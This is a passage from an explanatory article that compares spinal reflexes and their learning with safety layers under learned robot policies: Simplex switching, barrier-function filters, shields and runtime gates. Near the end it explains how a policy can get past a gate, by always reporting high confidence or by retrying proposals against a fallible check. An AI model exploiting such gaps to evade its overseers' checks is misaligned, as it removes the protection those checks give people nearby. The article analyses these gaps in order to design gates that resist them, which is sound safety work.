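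In their simulations, cutting *p* by 15% made the body's largest displacement 2.0% bigger without ankle stiffening and 3.6% smaller with it. These effects are modest. People do tense their ankle muscles more in the three situations, but Le Mouel and Brette had no direct measurements of how stiff the ankles became. On a platform 3.2 metres high, the H-reflex no longer shrank, and the reflex from a tap on the Achilles tendon grew. A person at that height may prefer a gain with more margin for error. Whatever the explanation, the gain depends on the situation, and people change it before anything disturbs them.

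### What the person intends to do

A reflex that varies with posture might still not depend on what a person is trying to do. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014) describes experiments on this question going back to the 1950s. Researchers told people either to oppose a sudden muscle stretch or not to. The instruction not to oppose it eliminated the latest, intentional responses and greatly reduced the middle ones, but had little or no effect on the earliest.

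Papaioannou and Dimitriou (2021), in *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, found an effect further upstream, in the spindles. They inserted fine electrodes into nerves in the arm and recorded from eight individual spindle fibres in six people. A target lit up on a screen, and the person waited for a signal before moving the hand to reach it. The spindle's firing rate dropped during the wait, starting about 80 milliseconds after the target appeared, if the movement would stretch the spindle's muscle, but not if it would shorten it. The hand stayed still, and the muscle's electrical activity showed no matching change.

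Reducing the signal in advance makes sense, because a stretch reflex would resist the planned movement. In a second experiment, with 14 people, a robot jerked the hand during the wait. The short-latency response of a chest muscle was smaller when the person was preparing to stretch that muscle. This effect disappeared when the muscle was already working against a load. Researchers often load a muscle to make its reflex easier to measure, which may explain why many earlier studies missed the effect.

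In *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026) compared the influence of intention with that of other factors by reanalysing two experiments with 16 people each. A robot first applied a steady force to the hand in one of two directions, or no force. One of four targets lit up, and after a quarter or three-quarters of a second the robot moved the hand 3.5 centimetres towards the target or away from it. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each factor affected seven arm and shoulder muscles in three successive time windows.

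| Time after the push began | Response | Main influences on muscle activity |
|---|---|---|
| 25–49 ms | Short-latency | Steady load, direction of the push, and the two combined |
| 50–74 ms | Early long-latency | Direction of the push, with a smaller effect of load; the target's direction also mattered |
| 75–99 ms | Late long-latency | Direction of the push and the target, and the two combined |

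By the last window, the shoulder muscles responded differently to near and far targets in the same direction. In the first window, the target had no effect in the first experiment and a small effect in the second. The experiments differed only in the size of the near targets. In the first experiment, the robot's push could carry the hand all the way into a near target, and Torell and colleagues suggest that the nervous system therefore had less need to prepare the reflex.

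That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. The regression also used averages across all participants, so it can't show how much individuals differ. The evidence here that intentions affect the earliest response comes from one laboratory, since Dimitriou worked on both studies. The shift from load to goal over the three windows is a much larger effect and agrees with the older experiments on instructions.

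### Where reflexes do take priority

The short-latency response therefore comes closest to the popular idea of a reflex. Withdrawal from pain is a more dramatic example. Someone who means to lift a pan but finds the handle hot will often let go before deciding to.

The brain still has some control over withdrawal. *Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014), a review of learning in the spinal cord, describes pathways from the brain that inhibit incoming pain signals and weaken the spinal withdrawal response. Expectation can engage these pathways, so a cook who knows the handle is hot and doesn't want to spill the soup may hold on long enough to put the pan down.

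Certain fish escape threats with a fast turn that they cannot stop once it has started, which some snakes exploit. The large neurons that trigger this turn are in the fish's brainstem, so it is better evidence that animals can have irreversible emergency responses than that spinal reflexes are irreversible.

Spinal reflexes override learned movement only in the sense that, for a few tens of milliseconds after a disturbance, they act on the muscle before any new command from the brain can arrive. Even then, the strength of the reflex depends on the task, the phase of the movement and sometimes the person's intention before the disturbance. Because the stretch reflex only adds to the existing command, a weak reflex in a muscle that the brain is driving hard may change the movement very little.

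### Training a reflex with food

The idea that the spinal cord is a hardwired reflex centre dates back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Marshall Hall. The adjustments described so far are compatible with it, because a fixed circuit could have an adjustable gain that later returns to its old setting. To show that the circuit itself learns, researchers need a change that lasts.

Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues began looking for one in 1978, first in monkeys and later in rats, mice and people. In the rat version, which Thompson and Wolpaw describe, surgeons implant recording electrodes in the soleus and a stimulating cuff around the nerve that supplies it. The rat then moves freely around its cage day and night. Whenever its soleus activity stays within a set range for about two and a half seconds, the cuff delivers a pulse and the equipment measures the H-reflex.

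For the first ten days nothing else happens. For the next 50, some rats receive a food pellet whenever their H-reflex is above a certain size, and others whenever it is below that size. A rat completes 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day. The background activity has to stay within a range because otherwise the rat could enlarge the reflex just by tensing the muscle.

The training succeeds in 75 to 80% of rats, where success means that the reflex changes by at least 20% in the rewarded direction. In these rats, the reflex ends up at about 175% of its original size after training to increase it and about 55% after training to decrease it. In the remaining rats, the reflex stays close to its original size, so the average change across all trained rats would be smaller.

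Wolpaw and a colleague trained monkeys to have a larger or smaller H-reflex in one leg, then cut the spinal cord to remove all input from the brain. The difference between the legs lasted for at least several days, so some of the memory must have been in the spinal cord. In later work, animals trained to have a smaller H-reflex had motor neurons with a higher firing threshold and more inhibitory connections.

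This kind of learning still requires the brain. Rats can't do it without the corticospinal tract, the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord. Experiments that damaged the brain after training indicate that the spinal change behind a conditioned reflex needs support from the cortex to last beyond five to ten days.

Human volunteers showed both a quick adjustment and a slow one. After four to six training sessions, they could make the reflex larger or smaller during a session, but it returned to its usual size outside the task. After 10 to 12 sessions, its size outside the task began to change too. Thompson and Wolpaw attribute the early change to immediate influence from the cortex and the later one to changes in the spinal cord. People completed 3 to 5% as many trials as the rats, and their reflexes changed less, growing to 140% or shrinking to 69% of the original size.

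Training can even help with the badly timed calf reflex. In a study of people whose spasticity impaired their walking after an incomplete spinal injury, 30 training sessions reduced the H-reflex in two-thirds of the trainees, who then walked faster and more evenly. The other trainees did not improve, and neither did people whose reflex the researchers only measured. Comparing successful with unsuccessful trainees gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups, since a milder injury might make both the training and the recovery easier.

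Ordinary life seems to change reflexes in similar ways. Professional ballet dancers have much smaller soleus H-reflexes than runners, swimmers and cyclists (Wolpaw, 2018, *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function*). People with small reflexes might be more likely to become dancers, but the training experiments make it plausible that years of practice shrink the reflex.

Learning one skill can alter a spinal circuit without spoiling other skills that use the same neurons. In healthy rats, the trained reflex was still larger or smaller during walking, but the rats kept their normal step length and symmetry because other muscles compensated. Wolpaw proposes that each familiar movement keeps prompting small corrections in the brain and spinal cord until the shared circuits settle into a state that suits all the movements. Wolpaw, who developed the conditioning method, acknowledges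 that this hypothesis needs further tests.

### Learning without a brain

In those experiments the brain did the learning and stored part of the result in the spinal cord. Whether the cord can learn by itself is more disputed. The review *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* traces much of the dispute to the assumption that learning a relation between events requires a brain.

In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) tested mice whose spinal cords received no input from the brain. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where one of the scientists works, describes the set-up in *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*. The mice hung in pairs with their hind legs dangling. One mouse in each pair received an electric shock whenever its leg drooped too far.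 Its partner received the same shock at the same moment, wherever its own leg was.

Within ten minutes, the first mouse was holding its leg up and avoiding the shocks, while its partner was not. The partner served as a control, because if shocks simply made legs tense, both mice should have raised theirs. The next day the researchers swapped the roles, so the first mouse's leg position no longer controlled the shocks, but the mouse still held its leg up.

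The team repeated the tests in six kinds of genetically modified mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Mice without one group near the back of the cord did not learn to avoid the shocks. Silencing another group, nearer the front, on the day after training made the mice behave as if they had learned nothing. Exciting this second group made mice return to the safe leg position 80% faster. If the raised leg were just a lingering effect of the shocks, it would be hard to explain why separate groups of cells support learning and recall.

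Earlier work with rats, which Grau and colleagues review, used a similar design and found the same basic result. But rats that had received shocks they could not control later failed to learn, even when lifting the leg would have prevented the shock. Six minutes of such shocks, to a leg or the tail, could block learning for up to 48 hours, and the block extended to the opposite leg. An irritant that inflamed one paw had a similar effect.

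An isolated spinal cord can also learn more useful movements than holding up a leg. Wolpaw cites experiments, dating back to 1951, in which cats with severed spinal cords learned to step better through training. *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery* reports that this kind of recovery in mice depends on a particular group of spinal neurons. However, all these animals had serious injuries, and a cord disconnected from the brain becomes abnormally excitable. Grau and colleagues also describe spinal learning as less flexible than learning in the brain. The experiments show that spinal circuits can learn, but not how much they learn independently in a healthy animal.

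### Running without the reflex

Another way to test a reflex's importance is to remove it and see whether the animal can adapt. In *Tuning of feedforward control enables stable muscle force-length dynamics*, Gordon, Holt and colleagues (2020) cut the nerve to a calf muscle in both legs of guinea fowl and immediately repaired it. The motor fibres grew back and the muscle recovered its strength, but its own stretch reflex did not return because the spindle fibres had lost their connections with the motor neurons in the spinal cord.

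The birds then ran on a treadmill with obstacles. The muscle became active 23 milliseconds earlier in the stride than in intact birds, even on level ground. When a bird stepped on an obstacle, the muscle increased its work by 3.9 joules per kilogram, compared with 3.6 in intact birds. The nervous system had adjusted its advance commands to make up for much of what the reflex used to do.

The compensation was incomplete. Intact birds kept the muscle active for longer when they stepped on an obstacle, by about 4% of the stride, but birds without the reflex did not. The test may also have been easy, because the birds probably anticipated the obstacles. In both groups, the muscle's activity started to rise 30 to 40 milliseconds before the obstacle changed the muscle's length or force. Gordon and colleagues also left the reflexes of neighbouring muscles intact, and these may have contributed to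 the compensation.

### What is inborn

The path from spindle to motor neuron forms early in development without any training, so an animal doesn't have to learn that a stretched muscle should contract. Walking reduced the calf stretch reflex almost to zero, and months of reward made it smaller or larger, but none of these experiments made a stretch relax the muscle through this path.

A pathway with only one junction can still change, however. Mitchell, Della Santina and Cullen (2017), in *Plasticity within excitatory and inhibitory pathways of the vestibulo-spinal circuitry*, stimulated the balance nerve in macaque monkeys. Within minutes, the neurons that receive its signals directly responded much less, and the monkeys' corrective reflex stayed weaker for up to eight hours. The junction between the nerve and these neurons is in the brainstem, so the result is only indirect evidence that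 spinal junctions can change.

Withdrawal from pain depends even more on experience. Normal adult rats almost always move a limb away from a painful stimulus. When researchers cut rats' spinal cords just after birth, the rats often moved the limb towards the stimulus as adults. Losing the brain's input so early could disturb the cord in several ways, but Wolpaw thinks signals from the brain normally help shape the direction of withdrawal during development. If so, rats are born with the tendency to jerk a limb when something hurts, but not with the ability to jerk it the right way.

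The basic connection and its sign are therefore fixed, at least in the stretch reflex, but the gain is not. An engineer copying this arrangement would make the link from sensor to motor permanent but keep its strength adjustable, down to near zero when the correction would make the machine trip.

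## How is a fallback layer built beneath a learned policy?

### Springs and brakes

Some of the protection beneath a learned policy needs no computation. Many robot arms have joint brakes that a spring pushes shut and an electromagnet holds open. When the power fails, the magnet releases and the brake closes. The designer doesn't have to foresee why the power might fail, because the brake responds only to the loss of current.

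A circuit breaker combines the monitor and the backup controller in one device, which opens when the current is too large. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives it as an example of a safety device that activates when a system leaves its normal operating states.

A spring in a robot's joint acts all the time, as a preflex does. Suppose part of an arm, with an effective mass *m* of 2 kilograms, hits a table at a speed *v* of 1 metre per second. If the arm behaves like a mass on a spring of stiffness *k*, the contact force peaks at *v*√(*mk*) after a time of (π/2)√(*m*/*k*). For a stiff arm, with *k* at 50,000 newtons per metre, the force peaks at 316 newtons after 10 milliseconds. With a soft spring of 2,000 newtons per metre, it peaks at 63 newtons after 50 milliseconds.

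A policy that updates 50 times a second might not issue a new command before the stiff arm's force peaks. The soft spring cuts the force to a fifth and gives the electronics time to respond. But its softness also makes it harder for the robot to put down a cup in exactly the right place, and the spring bounces unless the designer adds a damper.

Brakes have a similar limitation, since locking the joints works for an arm holding a box but not for a humanoid in mid-stride. A purely mechanical device is enough only when the same response suits every situation that triggers it.

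### How old a policy's information is

A more selective response needs sensors and computation, which take time. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. Figure's *Helix* announcement describes a trade-off in earlier designs, in which networks with broad knowledge were slow and fast robot policies were narrow.

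Designers partly make up for the network's slowness by having it return a batch of future actions, called a chunk, which a simpler loop carries out. The humanoid policy in *Language-Forcing* (2026) takes 91 milliseconds on average to produce a chunk of 48 actions. The robot performs 20 of them, at 50 a second, before it requests another chunk. The motors' controller therefore gets a new target every 20 milliseconds, but new images affect those targets only about every 0.4 seconds. If someone steps in front of the robot just after the policy receives an image, about half a second can pass before any command accounts for them.

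Other systems are faster. *ω-0* (2026), another humanoid model, takes about 0.14 seconds for each pass through its network and performs 8 of its 25 planned actions before taking a new image. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the planner updates about 10 times a second and the controller about 20 times. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) generates actions in one step instead of ten, which raised the rate from 15 passes a second to 55. In Figure's Helix 02, the network that turns camera images and touch into joint targets runs 200 times a second, and the layer beneath it, System 0, runs 1,000 times a second. These rates don't measure reliability, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates for its demonstration.

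A high command rate can also be misleading, because a policy may issue actions more often than it receives feedback. *vla.simd* (2026) distinguishes the two rates, since every action depends on an observation at least as old as the network's computation time. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that uses simulated robot arms, measured the effect on performance. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, normally issues an action every 50 milliseconds but runs its network only every 400 milliseconds. When the benchmark slowed the arm to five actions a second, the network ran only every 1.6 seconds. Acting without new observations accounted for about 78% of the resulting loss in performance. It mattered less for a policy that ran its network more often.

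The simple loop beneath a slow policy can already contain a basic fallback. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, whose policy plans actions at a rate of five per second. A separate loop sends commands to the legs 50 times per second. Between policy results, this loop keeps the body's tilt constant and sets the walking speed to zero, so the robot stands still if the policy is late.

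A missing command is easy to detect. A bad command that arrives on time is a harder problem, and solving it takes a monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed the Simplex architecture so that factories could replace control software without stopping production. The usual way to make such software reliable was to run copies of it on several computers and take a majority vote. This made upgrades awkward because a minority of upgraded copies would be outvoted, while a bug in a majority of them would determine the result. Sha and colleagues instead let different controllers run side by side and judged them by the state of the machine they controlled.

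*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with the task of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that is provably correct. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items. The routine then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program gets the order wrong or misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, and it comes quickly whenever the fast program works.

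With a physical machine, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. It rejects the command if recovery might fail and otherwise accepts it, however strange it looks. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a secondary one uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits where the secondary controller could take over.

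Hobbs and colleagues set out the switching procedure as an algorithm. At each update:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could keep the machine safe from that predicted state.
4. If it could, the policy's action goes to the motors. If not, the backup controller's action goes instead.

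The prediction in step 2 matters because the handover has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with a backup controller that simply brakes as hard as possible. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the distance it needs is

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 2 + 25 = 27 metres,

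where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay and *b* the braking deceleration. The policy can do what it likes at 40 metres. At 27 metres the backup must take over.

For a car, the check in step 3 takes one line of arithmetic. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state is inside it. Yang, Islam and colleagues derive the switching rule this way in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. However, according to Hobbs and colleagues, such calculations become intractable for machines with many moving parts, and the region they produce may be much smaller than the true one. If the region is too small, the monitor takes control from the policy when it doesn't need to.

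The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during operation, from the predicted state until the machine reaches a known safe state, such as standing still. This works better in a changing environment, but the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. The backup controller also doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the monitor can store the last escape route that passed the check. If the backup later proposes a bad route, the machine follows the stored one.

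Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small working example in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a rod upright on a free pivot at the arm's end. The learned policy is a neural network with 769 parameters. The backup controller multiplies the angles and speeds of the arm and rod by fixed gains and adds the results.

The monitor computes an index from the same four measurements. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should recover. The monitor updates it every 2 milliseconds, while the motor command changes every 4. If the index passes 1, the backup takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, since a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The monitor also switches to the backup if the network stops sending new commands. In one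 test, someone pushed the rod hard enough that the network began to lose control of it. The backup brought the rod back upright, and the network resumed control.

The network runs under Linux in one isolated part of the computer. The monitor and backup run in another part, and only that part can access the sensors and motor, so a Linux crash can't block the backup. Nesti and colleagues took a shortcut by having their monitor check the current state instead of the predicted one. In principle, a single bad command could carry the rod from inside the region to a point beyond recovery. They never saw this happen, and they argue that their estimate of the region is cautious enough to allow for it. That argument is reasonable for a pendulum on a desk but would be weak for a car.

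A machine can have more than one backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Its two backups were path-following controllers with different settings. A monitor accepts the policy's action as long as at least one backup could recover from the result. When neither could, the backup that most recently passed the check takes over. Each backup can handle some situations that the other can't, so the policy stays in control in a wider range of situations than it would with either backup alone. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

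### Safety filters and shields

Under the Simplex rule, the car drives at full speed until the obstacle is 27 metres away and then brakes as hard as it can. A safety filter intervenes more gradually. Most filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain in detail. It is a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

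d*h*/d*t* + *αh* ≥ 0,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. In the worst case that this rule permits, *h* shrinks exponentially, as *h*(0) · exp(−*αt*), and so never drops below zero. When *h* is large it may fall quickly, and as it approaches zero it may fall only slowly. Some earlier methods did not let *h* fall at all, which was stricter than safety required.

For the car, an obvious choice of *h* is the distance *d* to the obstacle. This doesn't work, because the rate of change of *d* is −*v*, which the brakes can't change instantly. A better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Ignoring the 0.1-second delay for simplicity, that is

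*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

If *u* is the car's acceleration, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

Suppose that *α* is 1 per second and the policy proposes to hold the speed steady, so that its proposed acceleration is zero. For a car still travelling at 20 metres per second, the filter does the following:

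| Distance to obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration sent to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | +8 m/s² | 0 |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

The filter starts to brake gently just inside 45 metres and would brake fully only at the last possible moment. A car with the filter on would already have slowed down before reaching 35 metres. A smaller *α* makes the filter brake earlier, so at 0.5 per second it would start at 65 metres. Full braking keeps *h* constant, so as long as *h* isn't negative, the filter has at least one permitted action. If *h* becomes negative, even full braking won't prevent the crash.

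For a robot with many motors, the filter finds the permitted action *u* nearest to the policy's proposal *p* by minimising ‖*u* − *p*‖² subject to the condition on *h*. For many machines the condition is linear in *u*, which makes this a standard problem that a computer can solve at every update.

Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. It took a line of algebra for the car, but Jäger and colleagues describe it as an open problem for nonlinear machines with limited motor power, a category that includes most walking robots.

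The nearest safe action can also be a poor one. If a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the safe action nearest to "go forward" may be "stop", and the robot can stay in front of the pillar indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses unwanted resting points of this kind, as well as paths that circle forever or run off without limit.

Engineers disagree about whether a filter or a Simplex switch gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, with switching between controllers, and describe filters as smooth. Jäger and colleagues favour Simplex partly because filters can chatter when small fluctuations near the limit turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because a filter's command changes smoothly with the state, but noisy sensors make the measured state jump. A Simplex switch chatters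 if it has a single threshold, but much less if it has separate thresholds for taking and returning control, as the pendulum's did.

Mixing the policy's and the backup's commands according to the danger avoids the sudden switch, but the mixture can be worse than either command. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an equal mixture steers straight into it.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. A robot that learns this way may have to fall down the stairs many times before it learns to avoid them. A shield is a fallback layer that is active during this training. Before each move, it works out which actions would leave the robot able to stay safe, and it either offers the policy only those actions or replaces a dangerous choice with a permitted one. If it replaces the choice, the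 designers have to decide which of the two actions to credit with the reward. Suppose the policy proposes walking off the top stair and the shield makes the robot turn around instead. If the training program rewards the original proposal, the policy may keep proposing it and come to depend on the shield.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats Simplex, barrier-function filters and shielding as one family, in which an unverified source proposes actions and a trusted gate passes or blocks each one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

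### Subsumption, where the higher layer wins

An older design looks similar in a diagram but gives priority to the opposite layer. In the mid-1980s, most researchers divided a robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998). *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed building the system from a stack of complete behaviours instead. Level 0 avoids objects, level 1 wanders around, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and higher levels make maps and plans.

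Engineers debug level 0 thoroughly and then never alter it. When they add level 1, it can read level 0's data and replace signals inside level 0 with its own. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because the higher layer subsumes the role of the lower one whenever it takes control. Level 0 keeps running throughout and needs no information about the layers above it.

Subsumption works well when a higher layer fails to respond. If the planner is late, nothing suppresses the lower layers' output, and the robot keeps avoiding objects. But if the planner sends the robot towards a wall, its signals can suppress the ones that would have turned the robot away. The Simplex architecture handles both failures if its monitor detects them.

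The higher layer doesn't have to suppress the lower one completely. One of Brooks's modules treats every point the sonar detects as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these repulsions to the direction another module is steering, and the robot follows the total. Signals converge on a motor neuron in much the same way.

Spinal reflexes resemble subsumption more than they resemble Simplex, since the stretch reflex runs all the time and the brain can weaken it. Because the brain usually has priority over the reflexes, they aren't a precedent for a safety layer that overrules the policy, though there may be other good reasons to build one.

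### When to brake

The 27-metre rule for the car works on a dry road. On a wet road, where the same brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 2 + 50 = 52 metres. If the backup still waits until 27 metres, the car travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and has 25 metres left in which to slow down. Its speed at the obstacle is then

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) = √200 ≈ 14 metres per second,

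or about 50 km/h. No part has failed. The sensors measured the distance correctly, and the brakes came on when they should have. The rule contained an assumption about the road, and the assumption was false.

It also contained several other assumptions. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time is wrong and the backup still brakes at a measured distance of 27 metres.

| Wrong assumption | True distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
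|---|---|---|
| None | 27 m | 0 |
| Wet road: braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 52 m | 14 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 35 m | 11 m/s |
| Car travelling at 30 m/s instead of 20 | 59 m | 23 m/s |
| Sensor places the obstacle 3 metres too far away | 27 m | 7 m/s |

A safety filter has the same problem, because its barrier function uses the same braking figure. At 45 metres, the filter in the earlier example calculates that *h* is 20 and lets the car continue at a steady speed. On the wet road, the true value of *h* is 45 − 50 = −5, so the crash is already unavoidable.

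Always braking at 52 metres would cover the worst case, but a driver on a dry road who plans to stop at a moderate 5 metres per second squared doesn't need to brake until 42 metres. The layer would intervene ten metres before that driver needed to brake, and each false activation carries some risk of being hit from behind. A monitor that estimated the road's grip and adjusted the distance would be better than either fixed rule. But the layer would then depend on that estimate, and grip is hard to estimate until the tyres are close to losing it.

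In all of these cases the right response was to brake as hard as possible, and the difficulty was choosing when. Auto GCAS was similar. The F-16 version always uses the same roll and pull-up, which pilots already knew from training. To find out when it should start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

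The best moment to intervene also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift, whose door sensor can be very cautious because doors that reopen for no reason are only a minor nuisance. But one pilot in the Auto GCAS research predicted that a single needless pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off.

Choosing what the fallback should do can be at least as hard as choosing when it should take over. An aircraft about to hit another aircraft close to the ground needs a manoeuvre that avoids both the other aircraft and the ground. A humanoid robot that has caught its foot might do best to take a quick step, crouch or fall on its side, depending on what it is carrying and who is standing nearby.

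## When does a fallback layer guarantee safety?

Companies update learned policies often, and a full safety analysis of every new version would take too long. A fallback layer can avoid this if safety depends only on its gate, the part that admits or blocks each proposed action. Engineers can then prove the gate safe once and retrain or replace the policy as often as they like. Wan and colleagues call this property "separation", and they worked out when it holds.

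### What the guarantee depends on

The gate needs a correct model of the machine and sensors that show what state the machine is in. The backup controller must work from every state in which it might have to take over. All of the policy's commands to the motors must pass through the gate.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong model of motion affects a safety filter, using a point that moves along a line. The point had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but it earned more reward the closer it got to a spot 2 units away. Its braking was limited, so it needed room to stop. With a barrier-function filter that took the braking limit into account, the point stayed inside whenever its starting position and speed made that possible. Another filter assumed that the point could change speed instantly. With that filter's constant *α* set to 0.5, the point stayed inside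 in 99.95% of runs but earned less reward. With *α* set to 3, it left the zone in every run.

Real machines never match their models exactly. When Jäger and colleagues simulated their delivery robot with the equations they had used to certify its backups, the monitor only had to predict one step ahead to keep the robot safe. They needed a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead it should predict on the real robot.

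A proof about a backup covers only the states from which engineers have shown that it can recover. Filters have a similar weakness, since their constraints can conflict and leave no permitted action, or the solver can fail or finish late. Zhang and colleagues designed a filter for the case in which no safe action exists. It is a neural network that receives the policy's proposal *p* and learns to return the action *a* that minimises

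‖*a* − *p*‖² + *λ* · max(*Q*(*a*) + *m*, 0).

Here *Q*(*a*) is an estimate of the worst harm that will follow action *a* if the robot does its best afterwards, *m* is a safety margin and *λ* is a large number. If some actions are safe, the second term is zero for them, and the filter picks roughly the one nearest to *p*. If none is safe, the second term outweighs the first, and the filter picks an action close to the least harmful one.

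The researchers pushed a simulated humanoid standing near a zone that represented a person. They allowed the robot to fall but not to enter the zone. With the learned filter, it stayed out in 85% of trials, compared with 22% without a filter, and under strong pushes it gave up its balance and fell away from the zone. The best of the simpler barrier filters also achieved about 85%, so the learned filter's advantage in this test was small. The learned filter has no formal safety guarantee because its network only estimates *Q*.

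A policy can bypass the gate even without a separate wire to the motors. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the policy reports high confidence. A policy that always reports high confidence then controls the motors directly. Their theory also assumes a single gate. A robot with separate gates for its arms and legs would need further analysis, because what one gate admits can affect what is safe for the other to admit.

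### Many tries at a fallible gate

Suppose that a gate tests each proposed action and wrongly admits a bad one 5% of the time. That sounds like a 5% risk, and it is if the policy makes one proposal. But many planners try again after a rejection, or generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes. If all the candidates are bad and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* gets through is

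1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The policy doesn't have to be trying to beat the gate for this to happen.

How much risk retrying adds depends on how the gate's errors are related. If the gate makes the same mistake about every candidate, retrying adds no risk. If its mistakes never coincide, the risk is 5% times the number of tries, so it reaches 100% at 20 tries.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the gate certify a whole set of actions at once. A proposed action inside the set goes to the motors, and any other proposal triggers the backup. Engineers must then ensure a low probability that the set contains any nonviable action.

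This works against any policy because a bad proposal can reach the motors only if the set contains a bad action. Retrying doesn't help the policy, because the gate checks every proposal against the same set. The argument holds even if the policy knows the machine's true state and the errors in the gate's sensors.

Conversely, whenever the set contains a bad action, a policy that knew the true state could choose it. The highest probability, over all policies, that a bad action gets through therefore equals the probability that the set contains one. No weaker test of the gate gives a guarantee that covers every policy. Wan and colleagues limit this claim to admitting bad actions, since an action that isn't provably recoverable may still turn out harmless.

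To build such a set, the gate first uses its sensors to estimate the range of states the machine could be in, then admits only actions that are viable in all of them. If the second step is exact, the only statistical risk is that the true state lies outside the range. That risk is easy to underestimate. If a state consists of 13 quantities and the gate has an independent 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

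Small risks also add up over time. Wan and colleagues show that

probability of a violation ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₜ + *η*,

where each *α* is the risk that the set is wrong at one decision (unrelated to the filter constant), and *η* is the risk that the engineers' proof about the machine and its backup doesn't hold. A gate that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 in an hour. Even with a risk of one in a million per decision, the sum is 0.18. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the range of states in a way that holds for the whole operation with a stated probability. The designer then counts that risk once.

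With all this in place, a poor policy reduces performance but does not change the safety bound. More of its proposals fall outside the set, so the backup takes over more often.

### Two roads that look alike

A gate can always be safe by admitting nothing. Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on how useful a gate can be when its sensors can't reliably tell two situations apart.

The car from the braking example is travelling at 20 metres per second and is now 53 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road it needs 27 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for now. On a wet road it needs 52 metres, so if it holds its speed for even a tenth of a second, it will have 51 metres left and will crash. The gate has to admit or reject "hold speed" when it is not certain whether the road is wet.

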